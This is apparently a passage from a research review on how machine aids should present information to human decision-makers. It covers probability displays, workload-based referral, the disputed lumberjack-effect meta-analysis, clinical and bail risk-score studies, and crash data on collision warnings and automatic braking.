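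The value of showing the probability therefore depended on which cases people had to decide. When people decided every case, showing it raised predicted accuracy by about six points. When the machine decided the high-confidence cases, showing it for the rest added only 0.3 points, because a probability near 50% gives people little information. At least in a task like this one, a designer who can automate the high-confidence cases may have little need to display probabilities for the others.

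People lost accuracy on the confident cases because they gave their own judgement too much weight. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers' analysis suggests that people responded about correctly to the machine's probability but were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a related problem among professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence.

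When the machine decides, nobody catches its confident mistakes. Among 1,000 statements rated at 81%, it would be wrong about 190 times. People would catch some of these errors but would also reverse some correct answers, and would end up with about 210 mistakes. Letting the machine decide is better only while its probabilities remain accurate, so a designer would still need to check a sample of the automated cases. The comparison also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

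The advantage of mixing may not last as machines improve. When the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best design still referred some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the machine. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that people do as well on statements the new model rates at 50% as on those GPT-4o rated at 50%. The statements a stronger model rates at 50% are probably harder for people too.

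Neither this experiment nor the life-support plant experiment compares a numerical probability, a recommendation and execution. The aids in the plant gave no probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues had no condition that simply told people "mark this as true". The six-point benefit of showing a probability might therefore come partly from learning which answer the machine favoured, which a recommendation would also convey.

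### Referring only as many cases as people can handle

The fact-checkers could take their time, but operators who receive too many referrals make more mistakes on all of them. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, included this in the rule for choosing cases. For each case, the system calculates

referral index = (expected cost if the machine decides) − (expected cost if a person decides while handling w cases).

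For a given number w, it is best to refer the w cases with the highest index. The system repeats the calculation for every feasible w and uses the one with the lowest total cost.

The next table shows this calculation for two objects on a radar screen, with a penalty of 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile object, as in the experiment. At light load, the person detects 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others, the rates achieved by correctly following the experiment's written decision rule. The heavy-load figures, 75% and 20%, are invented.

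| Machine's estimate that the object is hostile | Cost if the machine decides | Cost if a person decides, light load | Cost if a person decides, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.96 | 2.30 |

Referring the uncertain object to the operator is worthwhile whether or not the operator is busy. Referring the other object helps a little when the operator has time but does harm when the operator is busy. A fixed confidence limit, such as "refer everything below 95%", can't account for how busy the operator is.

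Kaza and colleagues first measured how often people made mistakes when classifying 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two minutes. A second group then worked with two methods of referral. A "blind" method always referred seven of 30 objects, regardless of what the machine had observed about each. The other used the index and rarely referred more than nine. Among the 14 people whose data the researchers kept, the total cost of errors was significantly lower with the index.

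Most of the benefit probably came from choosing the right cases to refer, since both methods gave people similar amounts of work. In the researchers' simulations, a version that always referred the same number of objects, but chose them by the index, did almost as well as the full method. Keeping the operator's workload steady may therefore reduce performance only slightly.

The measured error rates may be too low for an ordinary operator. The researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the assigned objects, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment, presumably those who coped worst with the load. A system tuned to the other 18 would refer too many cases to a slower operator, so the designer may need to measure each operator separately.

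## What the pooled studies show and why they are disputed

Most of the experiments comparing formats were too small to resolve their conflicting results, and their tasks ranged from flying in icing conditions to repairing a life-support plant. An influential 2014 meta-analysis pooled the results of 18 experiments, including those on icing, targeting and life support, to look for patterns that no single study could establish. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

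Its main finding, known as the *lumberjack effect*, is that more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the name with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Three of the four people who carried out the meta-analysis also wrote the 2020 article, which defends it against critics.

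### Turning experiments into ranks

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the analysts could not average the sizes. They used ranks instead:

1. They ordered the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with unaided work at 0.
2. They ranked the results of those conditions, for example from slowest to fastest. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.
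3. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (one ranking reverses the other) through 0 (no relationship) to +1 (full agreement).
4. They averaged tau over the experiments, giving each one equal weight.

Suppose an experiment compares a diagnosis, a recommendation and direct execution. People are significantly faster with direct execution than with either of the other two, which don't differ significantly in speed. Of the three pairs, two agree with the order of automation and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82, whether execution saved one second or one minute. The averages therefore measure how consistently results change with more automation, but not by how much.

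### The estimates

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Performance on a second task while the machine works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 | About 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if automation had no effect.

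The firmest result is that more automation helps while the machine works, since tau was positive in 12 of the 16 experiments and negative in only one. The evidence on workload is weaker than the published table's p-value of 0.056 implies, because the test statistic beside it (t = −1.28 from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

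The evidence of harm is also less certain than it looks because the analysts used one-tailed tests, which consider only effects in the predicted direction. Allowing for an effect in either direction roughly doubles the p-values, to 0.06 for return to manual control and 0.10 for situation awareness. But small experiments often miss real differences, which the method scores as ties, and this pulls tau towards zero.

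The estimate for return to manual control covers only cases where the machine broke down completely. When people followed wrong advice from the machine, the analysts counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness. The icing experiment contributes only to the estimate for performance while the machine works, even though its most striking result was the harm from wrong messages. The figure of −0.34 therefore does not measure how badly people perform with a misleading display.

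### Where the losses begin

The meta-analysis also found that the losses were greatest when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This step separates an information display from a recommendation, so the claim is very important for choosing a format. In the six experiments that included both sides of this step, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the machine worked and −0.90 for return to manual control.

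The second figure is based on only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure return to manual control. The same three researchers ran both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, operators showed signs of losing manual skill only when the machine carried out actions on their approval, and not when it just recommended them. A comparison between diagnosis and execution combines the effects of recommending actions and carrying them out, so it can't show which one matters.

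The pooled figure is thus poor evidence that recommendations weaken people's ability to take over. The evidence that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information comes from the individual icing and targeting experiments. The analysts recommend that operators keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out where taking over matters.

They also rejected the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best. Their results suggested that each increase in automation brings some benefit and some risk, even when the degree of automation is low.

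### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that these results come mostly from students doing simplified tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. The next table gives their values of tau, with a dash where an experiment had no such measure.

| Participants and task | Performance while the machine works | Return to manual control | Situation awareness |
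|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force personnel planning drone routes | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising several drones | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers detecting conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial pilots flying in ice | +1 | – | – |

These four experiments average about 0.05 for performance while the machine works, compared with about 0.66 for the 12 others that measured it. But the two drone experiments were very small, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other, and neither group was doing its usual job. The table is stronger evidence that researchers had hardly tested professionals than that automation affects professionals differently. Only one of the four measured what happens when the machine stops helping.

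In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) added two experiments from 2002 on systems that guide nuclear operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, at the French power company EDF, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. One of their tables lists the participants as licensed operators, but elsewhere they say that most were engineers. The participants also worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the computerized procedures.

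The dispute centres on the second experiment, reported by Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews worked in a simulator of a full nuclear plant, and each crew used manual procedures and three increasing degrees of computer support. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small valves over about half an hour. One of the small valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to block the leak. Two later disturbances in the same scenario triggered the relief system and exposed the fault again.

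According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have had a lower workload but handled the fault less well and known less about what the plant was doing. The researchers found no significant effect on workload or fault handling, and situation awareness rose with more automation. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

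### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system neither broke down nor gave bad advice. An aid that keeps working during a plant fault could well help the crew deal with it.

The meta-analysis counted the time people took to identify a fault while their aid was working as routine performance, meaning performance while the machine works. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table likewise listed the nuclear crews' performance as routine, but their 2020 article treats it as performance after a failure. The crews' result is evidence against the benefit of automation if it is classified as routine performance, but evidence against the harm if it is classified as performance after a failure.

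The reply is not entirely convincing, though. The computerized procedure could not continue because the stuck valve prevented the conditions for the next step from being met. A crew has to take over from a stalled procedure whether the cause is a software fault or a valve. Real automation often stalls like this in situations that its designers did not plan for. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about taking over, but none about resisting wrong advice.

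The objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The higher scores may show that operators understood the scenario well by the end, but they don't establish that operators followed events as they happened. The meta-analysis used a similarly loose measure, since it counted following wrong advice as a measure of situation awareness.

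The study was also small. With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences between those conditions. The crews could therefore have handled the fault noticeably worse with more automation without the result being significant. A later reanalysis added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). Its reported statistical power was 94%, which makes a large effect unlikely in these scenarios but doesn't rule out a small one.

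The operators' opinions did fit the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble staying involved in the work. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight than the original paper gave them. The ratings can't replace a measurement of what crews did. They could be an early sign of a problem that the performance measures missed, or they could reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

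The reply's last point shows that the experiment could not test the lumberjack effect, which is a trade-off between performance while the machine works and performance when it fails. According to the 2020 article, the experiment did not measure performance while the machine was working, so it could have cast doubt only on the failure side of the trade-off.

The evidence on both sides supports narrower claims than they first made. The meta-analysis shows that more automation usually helps people in laboratory tasks while it works, and gives weaker evidence that they then cope less well without it. The nuclear experiment shows that in at least one realistic setting this harm is either absent or too small to detect with eight crews. Wickens and colleagues themselves say that whether the effect applies to real work is an open issue.

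Another nuclear experiment supports part of the original prediction. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures. With the highest degree of automation, operators performed well and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness declined. However, moving from paper to screens changes how people find their place in a procedure and how much of it they can see at once, as well as the degree of automation.

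### What a ranking leaves out

The ranks record only the order of the conditions, so the step from a diagnosis to a recommendation counts the same as the step from a recommendation to execution, although only the second removes a chance to stop a mistake. Pooled ranks are therefore better suited to judging whether more automation helps than to choosing a format for a particular aid.

In a real workplace, even the order can be unclear. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check experts' classification of six nuclear scenarios by level of automation. They calculated the level in several ways, such as by how long automatic devices were active or how often operators replaced them by hand. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. According to an aviation report they quote, several airlines defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots but dropped them because pilots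 can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations.

Stated probability does not affect the ranking. Displays reading "tail ice" and "tail ice, 70% likely" automate the same stages, so the method gives no reason to rank one above the other. The 18 experiments also don't include McGuirl and Sarter's test of continually updated confidence or Wickens and Colcombe's tests of graded alerts. The meta-analysis is therefore relevant to the choice between information, recommendations and execution, but offers almost no evidence on whether an information display should include a probability.

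The analysts also did not compare each combination of person and machine with the better of the two working alone. People with an aid can do better than people without one and still do worse than the machine alone, as happened with the fact-checkers on statements where the machine was fairly sure. A designer needs that comparison to decide whether to keep a person in the decision, and a high tau doesn't provide it.

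Staging failures in experiments creates another difficulty. If a machine fails only once, each participant provides just one observation of the most important event, but if it fails repeatedly, participants learn to expect failures. Every scenario in the second nuclear experiment included a stuck relief valve, so crews may have been watching for one after the first scenario, although they still differed in whether and when they found the remedy.

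### Changing the degree of automation during the work

A later meta-analysis, *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), pooled 35 studies of systems that change their degree of automation as conditions change, for example by taking on more when the operator is overloaded. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, these systems improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (Hedges' g) and safety outcomes, such as the handling of failures, by about 0.30. They reduced workload by about 0.50.

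One reason for caution about these figures is that all three have a margin of error of exactly 0.25 in each direction, which would be surprising for outcomes with different numbers of studies and different amounts of variation. Another is that the comparison mixes fixed automation and manual control, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the switching and how much from having any automation. Johnson found that switching in response to the operator's state worked best, while switching in response to poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefit. Operators sometimes found it stressful that the machine might take over when they made a mistake.

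The studies provide little evidence on whether switching preserves skills, because only two tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no significant difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline because the machine had handled the critical parts of the task.

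## Field studies in hospitals and courts: risk scores with and without recommendations

In a simulator or computer task, researchers know the right answer to every case, and participants lose little by getting one wrong. Doctors and judges make decisions with real consequences, and many of them receive a risk score, which estimates the probability that a patient or defendant will have a bad outcome. Some systems show only the score, and others add a recommendation.

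Researchers have studied risk scores with and without recommendations in a Dutch hospital and in American courts. Professionals can follow a recommendation without deciding any better, so the outcomes for patients and defendants matter as well as the decisions. These outcomes are much easier to observe in a hospital than in a court.

### A risk score for nausea after surgery

Many patients feel sick or vomit after surgery under a general anaesthetic. Anaesthetists can prevent some of this with drugs, and guidelines advise giving more of these drugs to patients at higher risk. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, compared two studies they had run at the University Medical Center Utrecht. In both, they tested a program that calculates the risk from seven facts about the patient and the operation, such as age, smoking and a history of motion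 sickness.

The researchers first ran a trial that randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's risk on screen throughout the operation or to work as usual. The screen gave no advice on treatment. They randomized doctors instead of patients because a doctor who sees the scores may learn from them and treat other patients differently too. The main analysis covered 11,613 patients and the 57 anaesthetists who had each treated at least 50 of them.

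The treatment averages in the next table come from the trial's counts of patients who received no preventive treatment, one, two or more.

| Predicted risk | Treatments per patient, usual care | Treatments per patient, score shown | Nausea or vomiting, usual care | Nausea or vomiting, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% (lowest tenth of patients) | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 37–42% (a middle tenth) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
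| 59–81% (highest tenth) | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

Anaesthetists who saw the scores matched treatment to risk more closely. On average, they gave about half a treatment more per patient in the highest-risk tenth, and slightly less to those at the lowest risk. But overall, their patients were sick only two percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant.

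One likely reason is that patients whose anaesthetist saw the score received, on average, only about 0.1 more treatments each. If a treatment lowers the risk by about 30%, as earlier trials suggested, those extra treatments would reduce nausea by little more than one percentage point. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop of ten points.

Anaesthetists may also have learned little from the score. Without it, they already gave the highest-risk patients about four times as many treatments as the lowest-risk ones. The program was also only moderately accurate. Given one patient who would be sick and one who wouldn't, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

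Even the change in prescribing may not be entirely due to the display, because the researchers also gave the anaesthetists who saw the scores several teaching sessions on the program and the drugs, and personal feedback after a year.

### Adding a recommendation to the score

The researchers then reintroduced the program in the same hospital with a recommended treatment beside the risk. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) covers 1,483 patients who had surgery before or after this change. With the recommendation, anaesthetists gave patients at greater risk 0.5 more drugs on average, and the odds of nausea fell by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83). Among high-risk patients, the odds fell by 55%. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, as in the earlier trial, a 40% reduction in the odds would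 lower this to about 31%.

Kappen and colleagues concluded that a probability with a recommendation affects both practice and patients more than a probability alone. Their interviews and survey of anaesthetists suggest that this is because using a probability takes considerable mental effort, especially as doctors usually make this decision by intuition. The anaesthetists thought a recommendation could reduce that effort. The researchers also expect doctors to spend less time on a score if they consider other problems more important than the one it predicts.

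This is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigned doctors to one format or the other. The study with recommendations compared two periods, so other changes in the hospital between them could have contributed. Also, 34 of its 42 senior anaesthetists had taken part in the earlier trial and seen the results, which may have prompted them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider an effect of the recommendation plausible, because both prescribing and nausea changed in line with the patients' risk.

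The amounts prescribed also suggest that the format does not explain the whole difference in results. In the randomized trial, the highest-risk tenth of patients received about half a treatment more on average when anaesthetists saw the score, but hardly benefited. In the later study, treatment increased by a similar amount and high-risk patients' odds of nausea fell by more than half. The two groups of patients are not identical, and the recommendation may have led anaesthetists to choose better combinations of drugs. But a recommendation can reduce nausea only by changing treatment, and the amount of treatment seems to have changed similarly in both studies.

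The recommendation also contained information that the score lacked. It was largely based on international guidelines, whereas anaesthetists who saw only the score had to decide how much treatment a risk of, say, 60% justified. They seldom gave more than two treatments, even to patients who may have needed more. Some of the benefit might therefore have come from a clearer treatment policy, which the hospital could also have taught or printed on a card.

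Anaesthetists considered facts that the program did not include, such as how many opioid painkillers they expected a patient to need and whether a particular drug might disturb the patient's heart rhythm. These are good reasons to depart from its recommendations, so full compliance would not necessarily be best for patients.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The Utrecht studies tested the score alone and the score with a recommendation in different periods. A change in Kentucky law provides a cleaner comparison, although it concerns a very different decision.

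After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the person must deposit money to leave jail before trial. In the period studied, officers used a points checklist to estimate the risk that the person would miss a court date or be arrested again, and could tell the judge whether this risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for people at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

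The checklist stayed the same, so the law added a recommendation to a prediction that judges could already obtain. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction in about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, this share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of roughly half.

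That figure may overstate the effect of the recommendation because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some may not have done so before. Albright therefore examined cases close to the boundary between moderate risk (up to 13 points) and high risk (14 or more):

1. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the boundary than just above it.
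2. Before the law, this gap was 6.5 points. No recommendation existed then, so the gap reflected the risk labels and differences in criminal records.
3. The difference between the gaps, 6.2 points, is the effect of the recommendation if judges had always heard the risk level.
4. A similar comparison at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, suggests that judges had heard the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

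Judges waived money bail in only 16% of cases just above the boundary, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 30% to 40%.

The lower limit is uncertain because it treats the estimate of 80% as exact. Albright also had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. If judges had heard the risk level in only half of the cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect.

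Another comparison avoids this problem by looking at defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors on the checklist. A judge would have known that they were low risk without hearing the label, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Better information seems unlikely to explain this increase.

### Blame and the decision threshold

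Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge expects for a mistake. If a judge waives money bail and the defendant commits a crime, the public can see the error. But if the judge was following a recommendation, some of the blame falls on the body that wrote it, which in Kentucky was the state legislature.

In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected damage to their reputation from each choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and that the judge counts the blame for it as 10. The expected damage from waiving money bail is then 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the judge sets money bail, there is a 50% chance that the defendant stays in jail, which the judge counts as 3, so the expected damage is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The judge sets money bail because its expected damage is lower.

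If a recommendation to waive money bail reduces the blame to 6, the expected blame from waiving it falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the judge waives it. The estimated risk is still 20%, but the judge's threshold for setting money bail has risen from 15% to 25%. A risk score changes a decision by changing the estimated risk, while a recommendation in this model changes it by moving the threshold.

Albright could also test a prediction of the model. If recommendations only convey information, adding one to a risk level that judges already know should not change their decisions. If recommendations reduce blame, judges should make more lenient decisions wherever the recommendation applies, and Albright found that they did.

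The result counts against the pure information theory, but it doesn't prove that blame is the reason. Judges may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had put its wishes into law, or because explaining an override took some effort. Albright offers supporting anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. These show that judges care how a release looks, but not how much that concern affects their decisions.

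Evidence from elections also fits the blame theory. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, those up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The defendants' risk presumably didn't change with the election calendar, but a conspicuous mistake was more damaging to a judge near the vote. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the recommendation more often brought little visible gain in safety.

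If this theory is right, the designer of a recommendation influences the decision as well as the information. Kentucky recommended leniency in 90% of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. Albright calculates that, to match the judges' existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4 points instead of below 14. The same checklist could support either cut-off, and choosing between them means judging how much risk to accept in order to keep fewer people in jail.

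### When nobody can observe the mistake

Albright found that recommendations made judges more lenient, but did not measure what defendants did afterwards, so the study does not show whether the judges' decisions improved.

Reducing the use of money bail does not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. How closely judges followed the recommendations also varied enormously. This finding and Albright's could both be true if many of the people who no longer had to deposit money could have paid it and left jail anyway.

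Even complete records of later crimes could not show how often judges were right, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court learns whether defendants return for trial and avoid rearrest only if the judge releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decision determines which outcomes become known.

This problem was much milder in the hospital, because nurses could ask patients about nausea whatever treatment the anaesthetist had given them. Follow-up was still incomplete for 30% of the patients in the randomized trial, and the researchers had to estimate those outcomes statistically.

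Selective labels also help explain why blame is so one-sided. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can end up in the news, while jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble looks no different from a correct decision. Judges who want to avoid visible errors therefore have a reason to be too strict, and they won't learn from their own cases that they are.

### Judges with and without an assessment in Dane County

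A randomized trial can avoid part of this problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person leave without depositing money. In a randomly selected share of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on nine factors, including the defendant's age and criminal history.

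The assessment scores the risks that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends cash bail or a signature bond. Judges received both the scores and the recommendation, or neither, so the trial, unlike Albright's study, can't separate their effects.

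The researchers defined a correct decision by what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. Cash bail is an error if the defendant would have behaved well, and a signature bond is an error if the defendant goes on to misbehave. Only the second kind of error can be observed directly.

Random assignment still lets researchers compare total errors. Suppose the judge sets cash bail for 250 of 1,000 defendants with the assessment and 250 of another 1,000 without it. Of those released on signature bonds, 100 misbehave in the group with the assessment and 120 in the group without it. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would misbehave if released, so if 20 fewer of them received signature bonds, 20 more must have received cash bail. Because the judge set cash bail equally often in both groups, 20 fewer people who would have behaved well received it. The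 assessment therefore prevented 20 visible errors and 20 invisible ones.

More generally, if the two kinds of error count equally,

change in the share of wrong decisions = change in the share given cash bail + 2 × change in the share who receive signature bonds and misbehave.

The method works without knowing how many of the people given cash bail would have misbehaved, because that number cancels out. But it assumes that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed the defendants' behavior.

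The next table compares the judges' decisions with the recommendations. In the group without the assessment, the researchers calculated the recommendation but the judge did not see it.

| Judge's decision and recommendation | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, recommendation cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
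| Judge cash bail, recommendation signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges agreed with the assessment 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, so it influenced their decisions. But they required cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not they saw it, because seeing it made them stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of judges' decisions, and the share of wrong decisions was unchanged. This is a fairly narrow test of what an assessment can do. If the assessment only ever moved judges towards its recommendation, it changed about 6% of their decisions, too few for even a very good assessment to prevent many errors.

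The researchers also estimated how well the recommendations would have done in place of the judge's decisions. This is harder because the formula alone never set bail in the trial. If the formula recommends a signature bond but the judge sets cash bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved under a signature bond. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range within which the difference between the formula and the judge must lie.

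That range can still be informative because, in about 70% of the disagreements, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the defendant's later behaviour was on record. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the formula alone made significantly more errors than judges did, whether or not the judges saw the assessment. It tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions.

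The formula may have done poorly because its cut-off was too strict, even if its risk scores were informative. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judges' 25%. A more lenient cut-off with the same scores would have produced different errors. But a county that considered a missed violent crime far worse than an unnecessary cash bail might accept a stricter formula, even if it was wrong more often.

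In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges in their bail data were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The setting and algorithm differ from those in Dane County, so the findings don't contradict each other, but they have opposite implications for how strongly a display should steer the judge. A recommendation that reduces overrides should improve decisions in the courts that Angelova and colleagues studied, and could make decisions worse where judges overrule the algorithm for good reasons.

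## Service records of cars and aircraft that warn, direct or act

In the hospital and court studies, the machine informed or advised, and a person carried out every decision. Many cars, by contrast, warn of a collision and then brake, and some airliners instruct the pilots to climb and then fly the climb automatically. Their service records cover millions of vehicles and flight hours, far more than any simulator experiment. But nobody assigned the equipment at random, and the records don't include the accidents it prevented.

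### Collision warning and automatic braking

Forward-collision warning tracks the vehicle ahead with a camera or radar and sounds an alert when the gap is closing too fast. The alert is information, or a recommendation if the dashboard flashes the word "brake", but the difference matters little because braking is nearly always the right response. Automatic emergency braking is direct execution, since the car applies the brakes itself. Cars that have it generally have the warning too, so the service records compare a warning alone with a warning plus automatic braking.

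Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, linked police crash reports from 13 US states to manufacturers' records of each car's equipment. They worked with the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator share data. The table shows, with 95% confidence intervals, how much less often equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead than cars with neither system.

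| Crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% fewer (13 to 20%) | 49% fewer (48 to 50%) |
| With an injury | 19% fewer (13 to 25%) | 53% fewer (51 to 54%) |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 21% fewer (−7 to 41%) | 42% fewer (33 to 50%) |

Of every 100 crashes without either system, 84 would still happen with a warning alone and 51 with both a warning and automatic braking. Adding automatic braking therefore prevented about 39% of the crashes that would still happen with a warning alone.

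The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they couldn't calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they counted how often other cars hit it from behind, which should depend on how much the car is driven but not on its own braking system. Suppose that cars without the equipment hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and other cars hit them from behind 1,000 times, a ratio of 1. If equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead 408 times and other cars hit them from behind 800 times, the ratio is 0.51, a reduction of 49%. The researchers also adjusted for the car's model, the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

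This method overstates the reduction if equipped cars sometimes brake for no reason. When another car hits the braking car from behind, the method counts the crash as evidence that the braking car was on the road more. If sudden braking made equipped cars 5% more likely to be hit, the true reduction would be about 46% instead of 49%, and the extra crashes wouldn't appear as a harm.

The newest police-report figures are similar. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which covered 98 million vehicles and 16 states, put the reduction in rear-end crashes at 49%. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate a reduction of 55.3% in crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8% in crashes with a serious or fatal one. The reduction in all rear-end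 crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

That improvement is less certain than the overall figure. Almost all new cars now have automatic braking, which leaves few unequipped ones for comparison, and new cars with many assistance features tend to crash less anyway. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted an adjustment from the results for model years 2020 and later. Neither report updates the estimate for warnings alone, because few new models have a warning without automatic braking.

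### Could the drivers explain the difference?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared cars that had crash-prevention equipment with the same models without it. Claims Journal's *Rear End Crashes Reduced by Front Crash Prevention Systems* (2016) reports about 40% fewer rear-end crashes with automatic braking and 23% fewer with a warning alone. For rear-end crashes with injuries, IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reports a 42% reduction with one type of automatic braking and a 6% reduction with a warning, which was not statistically significant. People who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, which could explain part of these reductions.

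Both estimates could be too high if the people who bought these systems were more careful drivers. That would poorly explain the gap between the estimates, since drivers with warnings had often chosen safety equipment too. But manufacturers usually sold these systems in packages with other safety features, which may account for some of the apparent benefit of the brakes.

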